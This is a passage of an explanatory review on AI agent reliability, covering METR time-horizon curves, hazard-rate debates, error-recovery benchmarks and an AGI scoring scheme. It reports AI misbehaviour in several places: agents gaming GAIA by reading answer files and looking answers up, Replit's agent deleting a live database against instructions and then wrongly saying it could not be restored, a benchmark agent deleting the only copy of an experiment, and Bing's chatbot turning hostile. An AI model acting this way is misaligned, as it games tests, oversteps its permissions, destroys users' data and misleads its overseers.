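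### Two benchmarks and one setup

The comparison between models is uncertain because it uses only 26 τ-bench tasks. GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5% has a standard error of about seven points as an estimate for similar tasks, so a different selection of tasks could easily change its position relative to Gemini 3.1 Pro (82.1%) or Gemini 3.5 Flash (80.8%).

Each benchmark also used a single scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and passes results back to it. A scaffold can suit one model better than another. GPT-5.2 answered 33.2% of the GAIA questions correctly, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, released nine months earlier, answered 52.5%. This gap may reflect the scaffold as much as the models. Rabanser and colleagues plan to test commercial scaffolds such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

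While preparing the final version, the researchers discovered that agents could cheat on GAIA. The folder an agent worked in held a file with the right answer, the names of attached files identified the benchmark, and agents often went straight to websites that host the answers. The researchers removed the answers and the benchmark's name and blocked the common sites. They also found that the scaffold lacked a piece of software, which made agents fail every task with a certain kind of spreadsheet. Both faults distort measurements of reliability as well as accuracy, because an agent that always looks up the answer, or can never open the file, is perfectly consistent.

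The study switched off deliberate randomness, which probably made some agents look more consistent than they would be in use. Developers may want randomness because it raises accuracy. The study also includes no models from after May 2026, so it can't show whether GPT-6 Astra and other newer systems have continued the trend.

Neither benchmark tests systems over hours of continuous work. When Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot in 2023, long conversations led it to invent facts, turn hostile and, in one widely read exchange, urge a journalist to leave his wife. Microsoft responded by limiting the length of conversations. Rabanser and colleagues take this as a sign that small errors can build up within a session. They list how errors accumulate over longer work as an open question.

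## How does reliability change as tasks get longer?

AI agents succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person about an hour, and an 80% chance on tasks that take about 15 minutes. Nobody knows precisely how short a task must be for a 99% chance, because the answer depends on the shape of the curve relating success to task length in a region where there is very little data.

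### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced METR's time horizon. Skilled people attempt each task while being timed, and the geometric mean of their successful times is the task's length. If there are no usable times, an expert estimates the length. Agents then attempt each task several times. Task length measures difficulty, not how long the agent works, since agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

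For each agent, METR fits a logistic curve to the success rate *p* on tasks of human length *t*:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

The fit chooses two numbers. At length *h* the agent has an even chance, so *h* is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for *t* gives the horizon at any success rate:

*t* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β)

For 80% success, 1/*p* − 1 is 1/4, so the 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β). *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes GPT-5's August 2025 horizons from METR's report: 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. These imply a β of about 0.82. The same curve would put the 99% horizon at about 30 seconds, though METR doesn't publish a 99% figure.

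Between 2019 and early 2025, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months. METR's update of November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. It also adds longer, more open-ended tasks, and agents did worse on those that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed AI evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

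A horizon depends on the kind of work as well as on the agent. Kwa wrote for METR in January 2026 that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software and research tasks.

The trend in time horizons is better established than any single estimate. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The agent had solved so many of the tasks that few were left for finding where it starts to fail. In May 2026, METR began warning that its task suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

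The estimates of how long tasks take people are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but counting people's failed attempts as well as their successes raised the time horizons by 28–47%.

### A constant chance of failing

In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (May 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler curve. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work, however far it has got. In survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last, this is a constant hazard rate, and it produces the same curve as radioactive decay:

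*p* = 0.5^(*t*/*h*)

If a long task were a chain of steps and one failed step ruined the whole task, doubling the task's length would square the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

The horizon for a success rate *p* is then *h* × ln(*p*)/ln(0.5). For an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours, or 600 minutes, the 99% horizon is

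600 × ln(0.99)/ln(0.5) ≈ 8.7 minutes

Ord found that this curve fitted METR's data for AI agents about as well as the logistic curve, with one parameter to fit instead of two. It didn't fit the human data. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard predicts about 6% at 12 hours, but their success rate there was still above 20%. People may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or the human data may mix strong and weak performers, with the strong ones accounting for most of the successes on long tasks.

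### Ord's change of mind

Gus Hamilton then fitted a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard change as a task goes on:

*p* = 0.5^((*t*/*h*)^*k*)

The hazard is constant when *k* = 1, falls with time when *k* is below 1, and rises when *k* is above 1. Hamilton's estimates were below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. At *k* = 0.6, the hazard drops by about a quarter each time the agent gets twice as far into a task. An agent that catches some of its own errors might show such a decline.

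Ord accepted the result in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Every model's *k* was significantly below 1. The better fit alone would not have been decisive, because a more flexible curve always fits at least as well.

The table applies each value of *k* to a 50% horizon of 10 hours.

| | Constant hazard (*k* = 1) | AI models (*k* = 0.6) | People (*k* = 0.37) |
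|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 3 h 13 min | 1 h 31 min | 28 min |
| 90% horizon | 1 h 31 min | 26 min | 4 min |
| 99% horizon | 9 min | 31 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| Success on a 20-hour task | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Success on a 40-hour task | 6% | 20% | 31% |

When two agents have the same 50% horizon and only one has a falling hazard, that agent succeeds more often on long tasks but less often on short ones. Both agents have failed equally often by the horizon, but more of the falling-hazard agent's failures come early.

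The 0.4-second figure in the last column can't be right for people, who can do many things that take longer than that with 99% success. Some of METR's human testers failed for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of the task, and a curve fitted mostly to tasks of minutes and hours isn't useful for estimating performance on tasks that take fractions of a second. The 31-second figure for AI models is somewhat suspect too.

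### Why two good fits disagree about 99%

Hamilton found that the Weibull and logistic curves fitted METR's data similarly well, with the logistic fitting slightly better. But according to Ord, the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long as the logistic's.

On short tasks, the failure rate is roughly (*t*/*h*)^β for the logistic curve and 0.69 × (*t*/*h*)^*k* for the Weibull, where *t* is task length and *h* is the 50% horizon, so the 99% horizon depends mainly on the exponent. The fitted exponent depends partly on results from long tasks. Beyond the 50% horizon, a Weibull curve drops quickly unless *k* is small. If an agent sometimes succeeds on very long tasks, the fitted *k* has to be small, which also makes the curve predict more failures on short ones. A logistic curve has a longer tail, so it can fit those successes while staying steeper.

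For the 10-hour agent, a logistic curve with the same slope as the Weibull at 10 hours has a β of 0.83. Its 99% horizon is 2.4 minutes, about five times the Weibull's 31 seconds. If β is 1.13, the 99% horizon is about 10 minutes, which is Ord's factor of 20. Fits do differ this much in β. METR's original pair of horizons for GPT-5 implies 0.82, while Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gets 1.11 from METR's published runs. With the 50% horizon held at 2 hours 17 minutes, raising β from 0.82 to 1.11 would move GPT-5's 99% horizon from 30 seconds to more than two minutes.

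A small set of 10-minute tasks would not reliably show which curve is right. The steeper logistic curve predicts that the 10-hour agent succeeds on 99% of them, and the Weibull predicts 94%. On 20 different tasks, tried once each, that is a difference of one expected failure, which a single badly written task could produce. The two curves agree much better at lengths where failures are common enough to measure. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) reported similar agreement on maths problems, where exponential decay and a logistic curve ranked the models in much the same way and gave horizons of comparable size.

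Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because it seems more plausible in advance, but concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain.

### Does the hazard really fall within a task?

Zhao proves that success rates on tasks of different lengths can't show whether an agent's chance of getting through each hour changes during a task. Suppose that chance is always 90% for one kind of task and 40% for another, and half of the tasks at every length are of each kind. The agent's average success rates are 65% on one-hour tasks, 48.5% on two-hour tasks and 39.7% on three-hour tasks. Although the chance is constant within each task, these averages make it appear to rise from 65% in the first hour to 75% in the second and 82% in the third, because the harder kind makes up a smaller share of the successes as tasks get longer.

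Ord pointed out this possibility in 2025. Zhao shows that any logistic horizon curve with β of 1 or less could come from a mixture of tasks with constant hazards, and that the same curve could arise even if the hazard rose within every task.

The reason for the decline doesn't change the average success rate at a given length, but it affects how best to supervise the agent. If the risk of failing at any given moment falls as a task goes on, an agent that has got through the first hour needs less supervision in the second. If the tasks only differ in difficulty, finding out which ones are hard is more useful.

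Repeated runs of the same task can indicate whether the hazard changes within tasks. If every task has a constant hazard and the mix of difficulty is the same at all lengths, two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed as often as a single run of a two-hour task. In METR's data, both runs succeed more often than this for several leading agents, which points to a hazard that rises within tasks. In the older of METR's two datasets, the evidence was clear for all five leading agents. In the newer one, it was clear for three of the five agents that had runs from separate batches, but for none of the ten leading agents when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times.

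Even this result assumes that the start of a long task is as easy as a short task. Zhao tested this assumption by giving Qwen3-8B, a small open model, chains of 24 or 48 arithmetic steps with the same first 24 steps. The model got all of the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs with the shorter chain, but in only 573 of 800 with the longer one. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, did 31.5 points worse on the first 48 steps when the chain had 96 steps instead of 48. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for most of the drop in the first model and about half in the second.

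A longer task can make every step harder, which would also look like a rising hazard. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the second half of an arithmetic chain as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate value, its error rate returned to about the level of a short chain. Splitting an agent's long job at a point where the result is easy to check might therefore help, though arithmetic chains are very different from office work.

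### What it would take to measure 99%

Kwa estimates that measuring 99% horizons would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length. The rule of three gives the same number for a failure rate of 1%. The tasks have to vary because an agent may pass 300 similar ones and then fail on a kind that none of them covered. METR's suite had 228 tasks in total in early 2026.

Measuring a 99% horizon also requires the share of faulty tasks to be well below 1%. If grader mistakes made 2% of tasks at every length impossible, a perfect agent would succeed on only 98% of them, and its estimated 99% horizon would be zero. Kwa accepts that this level of reliability matters, since some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more.

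The 80% horizon is easier to measure but still depends on the choice of curve. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. If an agent fails a few of them, the whole fitted curve becomes flatter, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. In a March 2026 research note for METR, Barry altered Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better.

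Barry then tried about ten other ways of fitting the curve. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. One assumed that agents fail at least 0.5% of the time however easy the task. On that assumption, no task is short enough for an agent to succeed 99.9% of the time, whereas Ord's constant hazard would give the 10-hour agent a 99.9% horizon of 52 seconds. The curve that best predicted results on unseen tasks gave all agents the same β.

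Errors in the human times can also make measured 80% horizons too short. Barry estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of three of the true length, and that correcting for this noise might raise 80% horizons by about 20%, though the increase could be anywhere from 0% to 50%.

The 80% horizon also depends on whether it describes one typical task or an average over easy and hard tasks of the same length. Averaging flattens the curve of success rate against task length, which makes the 80% horizon shorter. According to Zhao, an analysis by Moss (2026) found that this distinction changes the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten.

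### The statistical re-examination of October 2026

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned a more basic assumption of METR's curve, that each doubling of human time is the same increase in difficulty for an AI system. They instead estimated the relationship between human time and difficulty from METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models.

Difficulty rose fairly steadily with task length, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly changed. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The paper's curves predicted results on held-out tasks better than the baseline on all 12 measures. This advantage came mainly from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for most individual models it was too small to be certain.

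The flat stretch is a particular problem for high-reliability horizons, because even a strong agent's 80% or 90% horizon can fall inside it, as GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes did. If an agent succeeds almost as often on 30-minute tasks as on 2-minute ones, a small change in its success rate can move the horizon several-fold.

Nguyen and Fithian also found that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, the agent either passed every time or failed every time. If an agent's chance of success depended only on how long the task takes a human, this would have happened in only about 60% of the sets. Repeat runs therefore add little information, and METR can't reach the precision that a 99% horizon requires by rerunning its existing tasks.

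One analysis does not dispute the exponential growth in METR's time horizons. It estimated each model's general ability without converting it into time, and the rescaled estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly. METR's chart may be a good record of improving ability even where the hours on its axis are misleading.

### Do high-reliability horizons follow the same trend?

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete at a given success rate. It expects horizons at higher success rates to grow about as fast as those at lower ones, because its 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates. In the original study, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213. Critics such as Gary Marcus object that progress looks different when a job requires at least 95% success.

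The critics are right about task length whichever of these curves holds. For the 10-hour agent, the 95% horizon is 44 minutes with a constant hazard and 8 minutes with *k* = 0.6. The remaining disagreement is about the rate of growth. Ord points out that horizons at every success rate grow by the same factor only if the hazard falls by that factor throughout the task. An agent could instead improve mainly on long tasks and still make occasional mistakes on short ones, in which case its 99% horizon would grow more slowly than its horizons at lower success rates.

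The close match between METR's doubling times for the 50% and 80% horizons, 212 and 213 days, is weaker evidence of a common trend than it appears. As Kwa acknowledges, the two horizons aren't independent measurements, because both come from the same two-parameter curve. If all agents share one slope β, as in the fit that predicted best, the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon for every agent, so the doubling times are identical by construction.

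The published pairs for individual agents have in fact moved apart:

| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 4 |
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 5 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | a little over 1 h | about 11 |

This is weak evidence for the critics, because METR changed its tasks and corrected its fitting method between the first row and the last, and Opus 4.6's figures are the most sensitive to the choice of curve. With Barry's altered results for the shortest tasks, Opus 4.6's ratio would be between 4 and 5, the same as for the older agents.

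Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure for its agents' research work and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted.

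A gap that large is a reason to doubt METR's horizons as a forecast for a real workplace, but the 80% threshold may not be the cause. The work inside these companies is messier than METR's tasks, and horizons differ between kinds of work by factors of this size even at 50% success. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the tasks may have been impossible. If more than a fifth were, no agent could have an 80% horizon. Making the same comparison at 50% would help, because a much smaller gap would suggest that reliability is the cause, while a similar gap would suggest that the kind of work is.

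Even if METR is right about the trend, agents would reach high reliability on tasks of a given length well after they reach 50%. If all horizons double every 3.6 months and the hazard is constant, the 99% horizon would reach 10 hours about 22 months after the 50% horizon did. If *k* is 0.6 instead, the lag would be about three years. In 2025, Ord estimated a lag of about four years, assuming a constant hazard and a doubling time of seven months.

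## How well do AI systems recover from their own mistakes?

Newer agents repair their own mistakes more often than older agents do. But they still miss many errors that produce no warning, and they sometimes complete a task without undoing the damage their mistakes caused.

### The steps of recovery

| Step | At the refund desk | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the error | The agent sees that it entered $900 instead of $90 | Share of errors that the agent acknowledges or acts on |
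| Find its cause | It traces the amount to a misread ticket price | Share of cases in which it identifies the first wrong step |
| Undo or contain the damage | It cancels the payment before the bank sends it | Share of errors whose effects are gone at the end, with nothing else damaged |
| Resume the task | It pays $90 and closes the ticket | Share of corrected runs that complete the task |

The recovery rate covers the whole sequence. It is the share of errors after which the system still completes the task correctly.

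Agents often fail to notice their mistakes, which is the first step in recovering from them. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, terminal use and biology, in which people had marked the first mistake. In 38.5% of the runs with a mistake, the agent never noticed it. Finding the cause is also hard, even for a model that only has to read the record of a run. The best of six leading models located the first mistake in 26.8% of software runs and 32.3% of terminal runs. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), accuracy at this task was 11 to 22 points lower on the longest quarter of runs.

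An agent can also recover from a mistake without ever identifying it as one. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a shopping agent that keeps switching between two product pages, although it already has the information it needs, and eventually escapes the loop and picks the right product.

### What recovery does to long tasks

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of an error at each of 100 steps, and any unrepaired error ruins the task. Its chance of success is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. If it catches and repairs nine in ten errors, only 0.1% of steps leave an unrepaired error, and the chance rises to 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 90%. In general, with an error rate *e*, a repair rate *r* and *n* steps,

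chance of success = (1 − *e*(1 − *r*))ⁿ

Repairing nine in ten errors helps as much as making 90% fewer errors. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use a model in which the chance of failure is the same at each step, just as it is the same for each minute in Ord's constant-hazard model. An agent that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing 69 steps, which rises to 693 steps at 99.9%.

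The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that repairs take no extra steps. It also assumes that any unrepaired error makes the task fail, which is only roughly true. Duan and colleagues examined 727 runs that contained errors. Agents completed 60.0% of the tasks when they had repaired every error, 18.0% when they had repaired some and 20.6% when they had repaired none. Repairing most of the errors in a run may therefore help little if one remains.

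### Why recovery rates differ so much

Published recovery rates depend heavily on what counts as an error. Snorkel AI, a company that sells training data, studied 1,805 runs of coding tasks and counted problems such as a mistyped command as errors. Successful runs recovered from 95% of their errors. But a run is unlikely to succeed unless it recovers from most of its errors, so this figure only weakly supports the company's conclusion that recovery matters more than avoiding errors. Failed runs also had about 30% more errors (2.71 per task against 2.09).

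Two other studies use errors that are easier to miss. *UndoBench* (2026) withholds the confirmation after an agent changes something, so the agent can't tell whether the change went through. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) starts agents just after an earlier agent has made a mistake that triggered no warning, such as turning on roaming for the wrong phone line.

| | What counts as an error | What counts as recovery | Recovery rate |
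|---|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues, desktop tasks | Any error found in the run | The agent resolves that error | 54.8% |
| Duan and colleagues, web tasks | Any error found in the run | The agent resolves that error | 32.8% |
| *UndoBench* | A missing confirmation | Success on a task the agent can do without the fault | 46.7% |
| Rahman and colleagues | The first mistake in a run | The agent solves the task | 30.5% |
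| *SecondChance*, best of 12 models | A wrong change still in place | The agent undoes it, completes the task and tells the user, if there is one | 16% |

Recovery also depends on the feedback an agent gets. Rahman and colleagues report that software agents often fail to notice their mistakes but recover anyway, because feedback from the environment shows them what went wrong. Terminal agents more often notice a mistake but fail to recover from it.

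In the desktop results of Duan and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 45.6% of its errors and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 65.9%. Sonnet 4.5 also made about half as many errors per run, so unrepaired errors fell by two thirds, from about 1.05 per run to 0.35. Kimi K2.5 repaired a smaller share of its errors than Sonnet 4.5, 60.9%, but left slightly fewer unrepaired, 0.31 per run. A model that avoids the easy mistakes may have a lower recovery rate because its remaining mistakes are harder to repair, so the number of unrepaired errors is often the better measure.

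### Correcting the user but not itself

A model may leave an error in its own answer because it lacks the knowledge to correct it, or because it has the knowledge but fails to use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these cases by putting the same error, such as the statement that 1 + 1 is 3, either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then had to continue.

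Tsui compares how often a model reaches the right answer when an error is its own and when the error is the user's. The blind spot is 1 minus the ratio of the first rate to the second, so a model with rates of 20% and 80% has a blind spot of 1 − 20/80 = 75%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open non-reasoning models. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%, so the models had much of the knowledge they needed to correct their errors.

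Tsui attributes the blind spot to training examples, which mostly show polished answers. In several standard training sets, the typical example contains no words that introduce a correction, such as "wait" or "hold on". Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples that included corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%.

These errors were planted, however. When Tsui took errors that models had made themselves and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. The models may have lacked the knowledge to correct the rest, so the 64.5% figure doesn't show how often models in ordinary use overlook errors they could fix.

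The effect has largely disappeared in reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1 and the reasoning mode of Qwen3, both from 2025, had little or no blind spot, and some reasoning models did slightly better when the error was their own. Since the leading models of 2026 also reason before answering, this weakness is probably much smaller in them. But *SecondChance* shows that many recent models still miss errors in a long record of actions. On its customer-service tasks, GPT-6.1-sol told the user about the error in 74% of the runs where it had no repair plan. The other 11 models each did so in at most 6% of such runs.

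### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues tested whether earlier mistakes make later ones more likely. They gave models a list of common words, each with a number. In each turn, the model received a word from the list and had to add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models were almost always right on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

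Sinha and colleagues then edited the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the totals were wrong. They scored only whether the model added the next number correctly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. At turn 100, accuracy fell as the share of wrong totals rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect when the record was correct, but they too got worse when it contained errors. The researchers suggest that a model trained to continue a text in the most likely way will continue a text full of errors with more errors.

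When Qwen3 used its reasoning mode, earlier mistakes no longer made later ones more likely, even when every earlier total was wrong. Telling models to check their previous answers was less successful, because the checks took up space in the context window and sometimes introduced new arithmetic errors. Deleting older turns helped, but this works only for tasks like keeping a running total, where the latest state contains everything the model needs.

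Rahman and colleagues studied longer tasks, with runs by GPT-5 and other recent models, and found that errors still cluster. After a wrong step, the next step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong as after a correct one. As with hazard rates, a mix of hard and easy tasks could produce this pattern without one error causing the next. Agents can also carry a mistake forward without becoming more likely to make new ones. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes agents that build a table with a missing filter or a wrong ID and then reuse it as if it were correct, so the final report can match the table and still be wrong.

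### Instructions that arrive in pieces

People often explain what they want over several messages. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split 600 complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message. In one maths problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60. A model given only this may answer three hours. The user then adds that two melt every 15 minutes, which makes the correct answer five hours.

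When models received instructions one piece at a time, their performance fell by an average of 39% across 15 models and six kinds of task. They kept 95% of their original performance when they received the same pieces as a single list, so the rewording was not the main cause of the drop. Models tended to answer too early, fill in missing details with guesses and then keep relying on those guesses. They could often still do the task, and their scores in good runs fell by only 16%, but the gap between good and bad runs of the same instruction more than doubled.

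The reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, declined about as much as the others, possibly because their longer replies contained more assumptions. Restating every piece of the instruction in a final message raised GPT-4o's score on four of the tasks from 59.1 to 76.6, still below the 93.0 it scored when it received the whole instruction at the start.

The drop in accuracy when instructions come in pieces has shrunk only a little. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test on newer models and found a drop of 33%, though some lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. All five models in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) also did worse under these conditions. Training may be able to fix much of this. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports largely closing the gap in five models by training them to use their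 own responses to the full instructions as a guide when details came gradually.

### Starting from another agent's failure

In August 2025 the company Letta released Recovery-Bench, which tests whether an agent can take over a task after another agent has failed at it. GPT-4o-mini first attempted tasks in a computer terminal. Other models then started from its failed runs, with the files it had changed and the commands it had tried (Letta, *Introducing Recovery-Bench*, 2025).

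The models solved an average of 26.3% of tasks from a clean start and 11.2% from the failed state. Part of the drop may have come from the choice of tasks, since the failed-state test used only tasks that GPT-4o-mini couldn't solve. Claude 4 Sonnet did best from a clean start but ranked third at recovery. GPT-5 ranked first at recovery, although it solved only 20.2% of tasks from a clean start.

Letta also varied what the second agent received. The changed files alone lowered its performance, a summary of the earlier actions lowered it further, and the full record lowered it most. In these tests, the record seems to have mainly misled the agent rather than helped it find the mistake.

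*SecondChance* tests newer models in a similar way, with 129 errors and four levels of help. It tests GPT-6.1-sol on only 75 of those errors, so the two halves of the table cover different sets of errors.

| Help given | GPT-6.1-sol undoes the error | GPT-6.1-sol recovers fully | All models undo the error | All models recover fully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| A notice that an earlier action was wrong | 21% | 15% | 2% | 2% |
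| The location of the error | 27% | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| A repair plan | 43% | 27% | 11% | 5% |

Telling most models that they had made an error, or even where it was, made almost no difference, so noticing the error can't be the only obstacle. These rates include 15 errors that nobody could have fixed and 57 for which the researchers found no fix. On the 37 customer-service and tool-use errors that the researchers had shown to be fixable, the best model with a plan recovered fully in 54% of cases. *SecondChance* and Recovery-Bench use different tasks, so comparing them can't show how much the loss has shrunk, but recovery is clearly still hard for current models.

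It also shows that a pass/fail grade can hide damage. Agents successfully completed 84 runs on tasks involving everyday apps, but in 40 of them they left the original error in place, such as a duplicate payment.

### Breakdowns in a simulated business

*Vending-Bench* (2025) has an agent run a simulated vending machine business over a long period. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated an order as delivered before it had arrived, and could not stock the machine. It searched for a support team that didn't exist, sent increasingly urgent emails and declared the business closed after about 18 simulated days. When the business kept incurring fees, it reported them as unauthorised. The agent had detected a problem but misidentified the cause. Waiting for the delivery would probably have solved it.

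According to the survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026), capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that broke down, and the models rarely recovered. The breakdowns were not clearly linked to the model running out of space for its record of the run, so more memory alone might not prevent them.

A second version, Vending-Bench 2, runs for a simulated year. *AutoVend* (2026) points out that business simulations score agents mainly on their final financial result, which reveals little about why they succeed or fail. A higher average balance doesn't show that newer models break down less often, because it could also come from better trading in the runs that were already going well.

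### When an error can't be undone

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told it not to make changes without permission, but by his account it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies. When he questioned it, the agent wrote that it had deleted the database and that it had "panicked". This is poor evidence of why the deletion happened, because a language model can produce a plausible account of its behaviour without access to what caused it.

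The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data. He tried Replit's rollback function anyway, and it worked. If he had believed the agent, he could have lost the data permanently. Replit apologised and began automatically separating test databases from live ones.

Rahman and colleagues describe a worse outcome in a benchmark run published in 2026. An agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find. The directory contained the only copy of a long experiment, but the benchmark scored the run as solved.

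Some errors can't be repaired once they happen. Dokme and colleagues followed 30 runs step by step to see when repair became impossible. They could identify the exact moment in nine runs, and in all nine it was the wrong action itself. In 14 others, repair was still possible at the end of the run. Better detection would help in those 14 runs, but only preventing the wrong action would have helped in the nine.

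### What designers do about it

A checkpoint is a saved state that an agent can return to. In *Lost in Recovery* (2026), computer-using agents did better when researchers returned them to a correct earlier state than after a simple reset of the computer. This shows how much a good checkpoint could help, but the researchers chose the state. An agent working alone would have to identify when it made its first mistake, which even leading models usually get wrong.

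Restoring a checkpoint also can't undo a sent email or a payment. *Agent Disaster Recovery* (2026), an engineering blog post on tianpan.co, recommends saving the state before every tool call and giving each request a fixed key, so that a repeated payment request goes through only once. Making requests safe to repeat is called idempotency. In *UndoBench*, it raised the recovery rate from 42.8% with plain retries to 53.5%.

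If an agent can work on copies, it can also attempt a task several times before any of its changes take effect. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model to find mistakes and used it to choose the best of several runs. This raised the success rate from 81.8% to 90.2% on terminal tasks, but only from 75.6% to 78.0% on software repairs.

Designers can require a person's approval for actions that can't be undone. Software should enforce this requirement, for example by blocking database deletions until a person approves them, because an instruction like Lemkin's in the Replit case works only if the agent follows it. But recovery can take longer when the agent has to ask. On the customer-service tasks in *SecondChance*, GPT-6.1-sol needed a median of 15 calls to recover fully when its repair plan told it to ask the user first, compared with 11 without a plan. Dokme and colleagues don't measure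 how much damage such requests prevent.

An agent can also hand the whole problem to a person, but doing so after every error would waste effort, because half of the desktop recoveries that Duan and colleagues measured took no more than two steps. The team trained a system to predict which errors an agent would fail to repair. Depending on the model, it identified 59% to 75% of those errors, and about 70% of its warnings were correct. They haven't tested whether acting on the warnings improves results.

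AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, warns that retrying every kind of failure delays the human help that some failures need. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) expects more serious cases, in which agents responsible for keeping a service running try to fix an outage and make it worse. The engineers who take over would have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents had changed, possibly while the agents were still making changes.

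## How do measures of general intelligence treat weak spots?

Measuring general intelligence requires combining scores from many abilities and deciding how far a strength in one can make up for a weakness in another. GPT-5's overall score ranges from 58% to zero depending on the formula, even with the same published profile of abilities.

### Averaging ten abilities

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They score AI on ten abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, psychologists' leading model of human intelligence, which groups abilities by which test scores rise and fall together. Each ability is worth up to ten points, and the total is the AGI score.

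| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **AGI score** | **27%** | **57%** |

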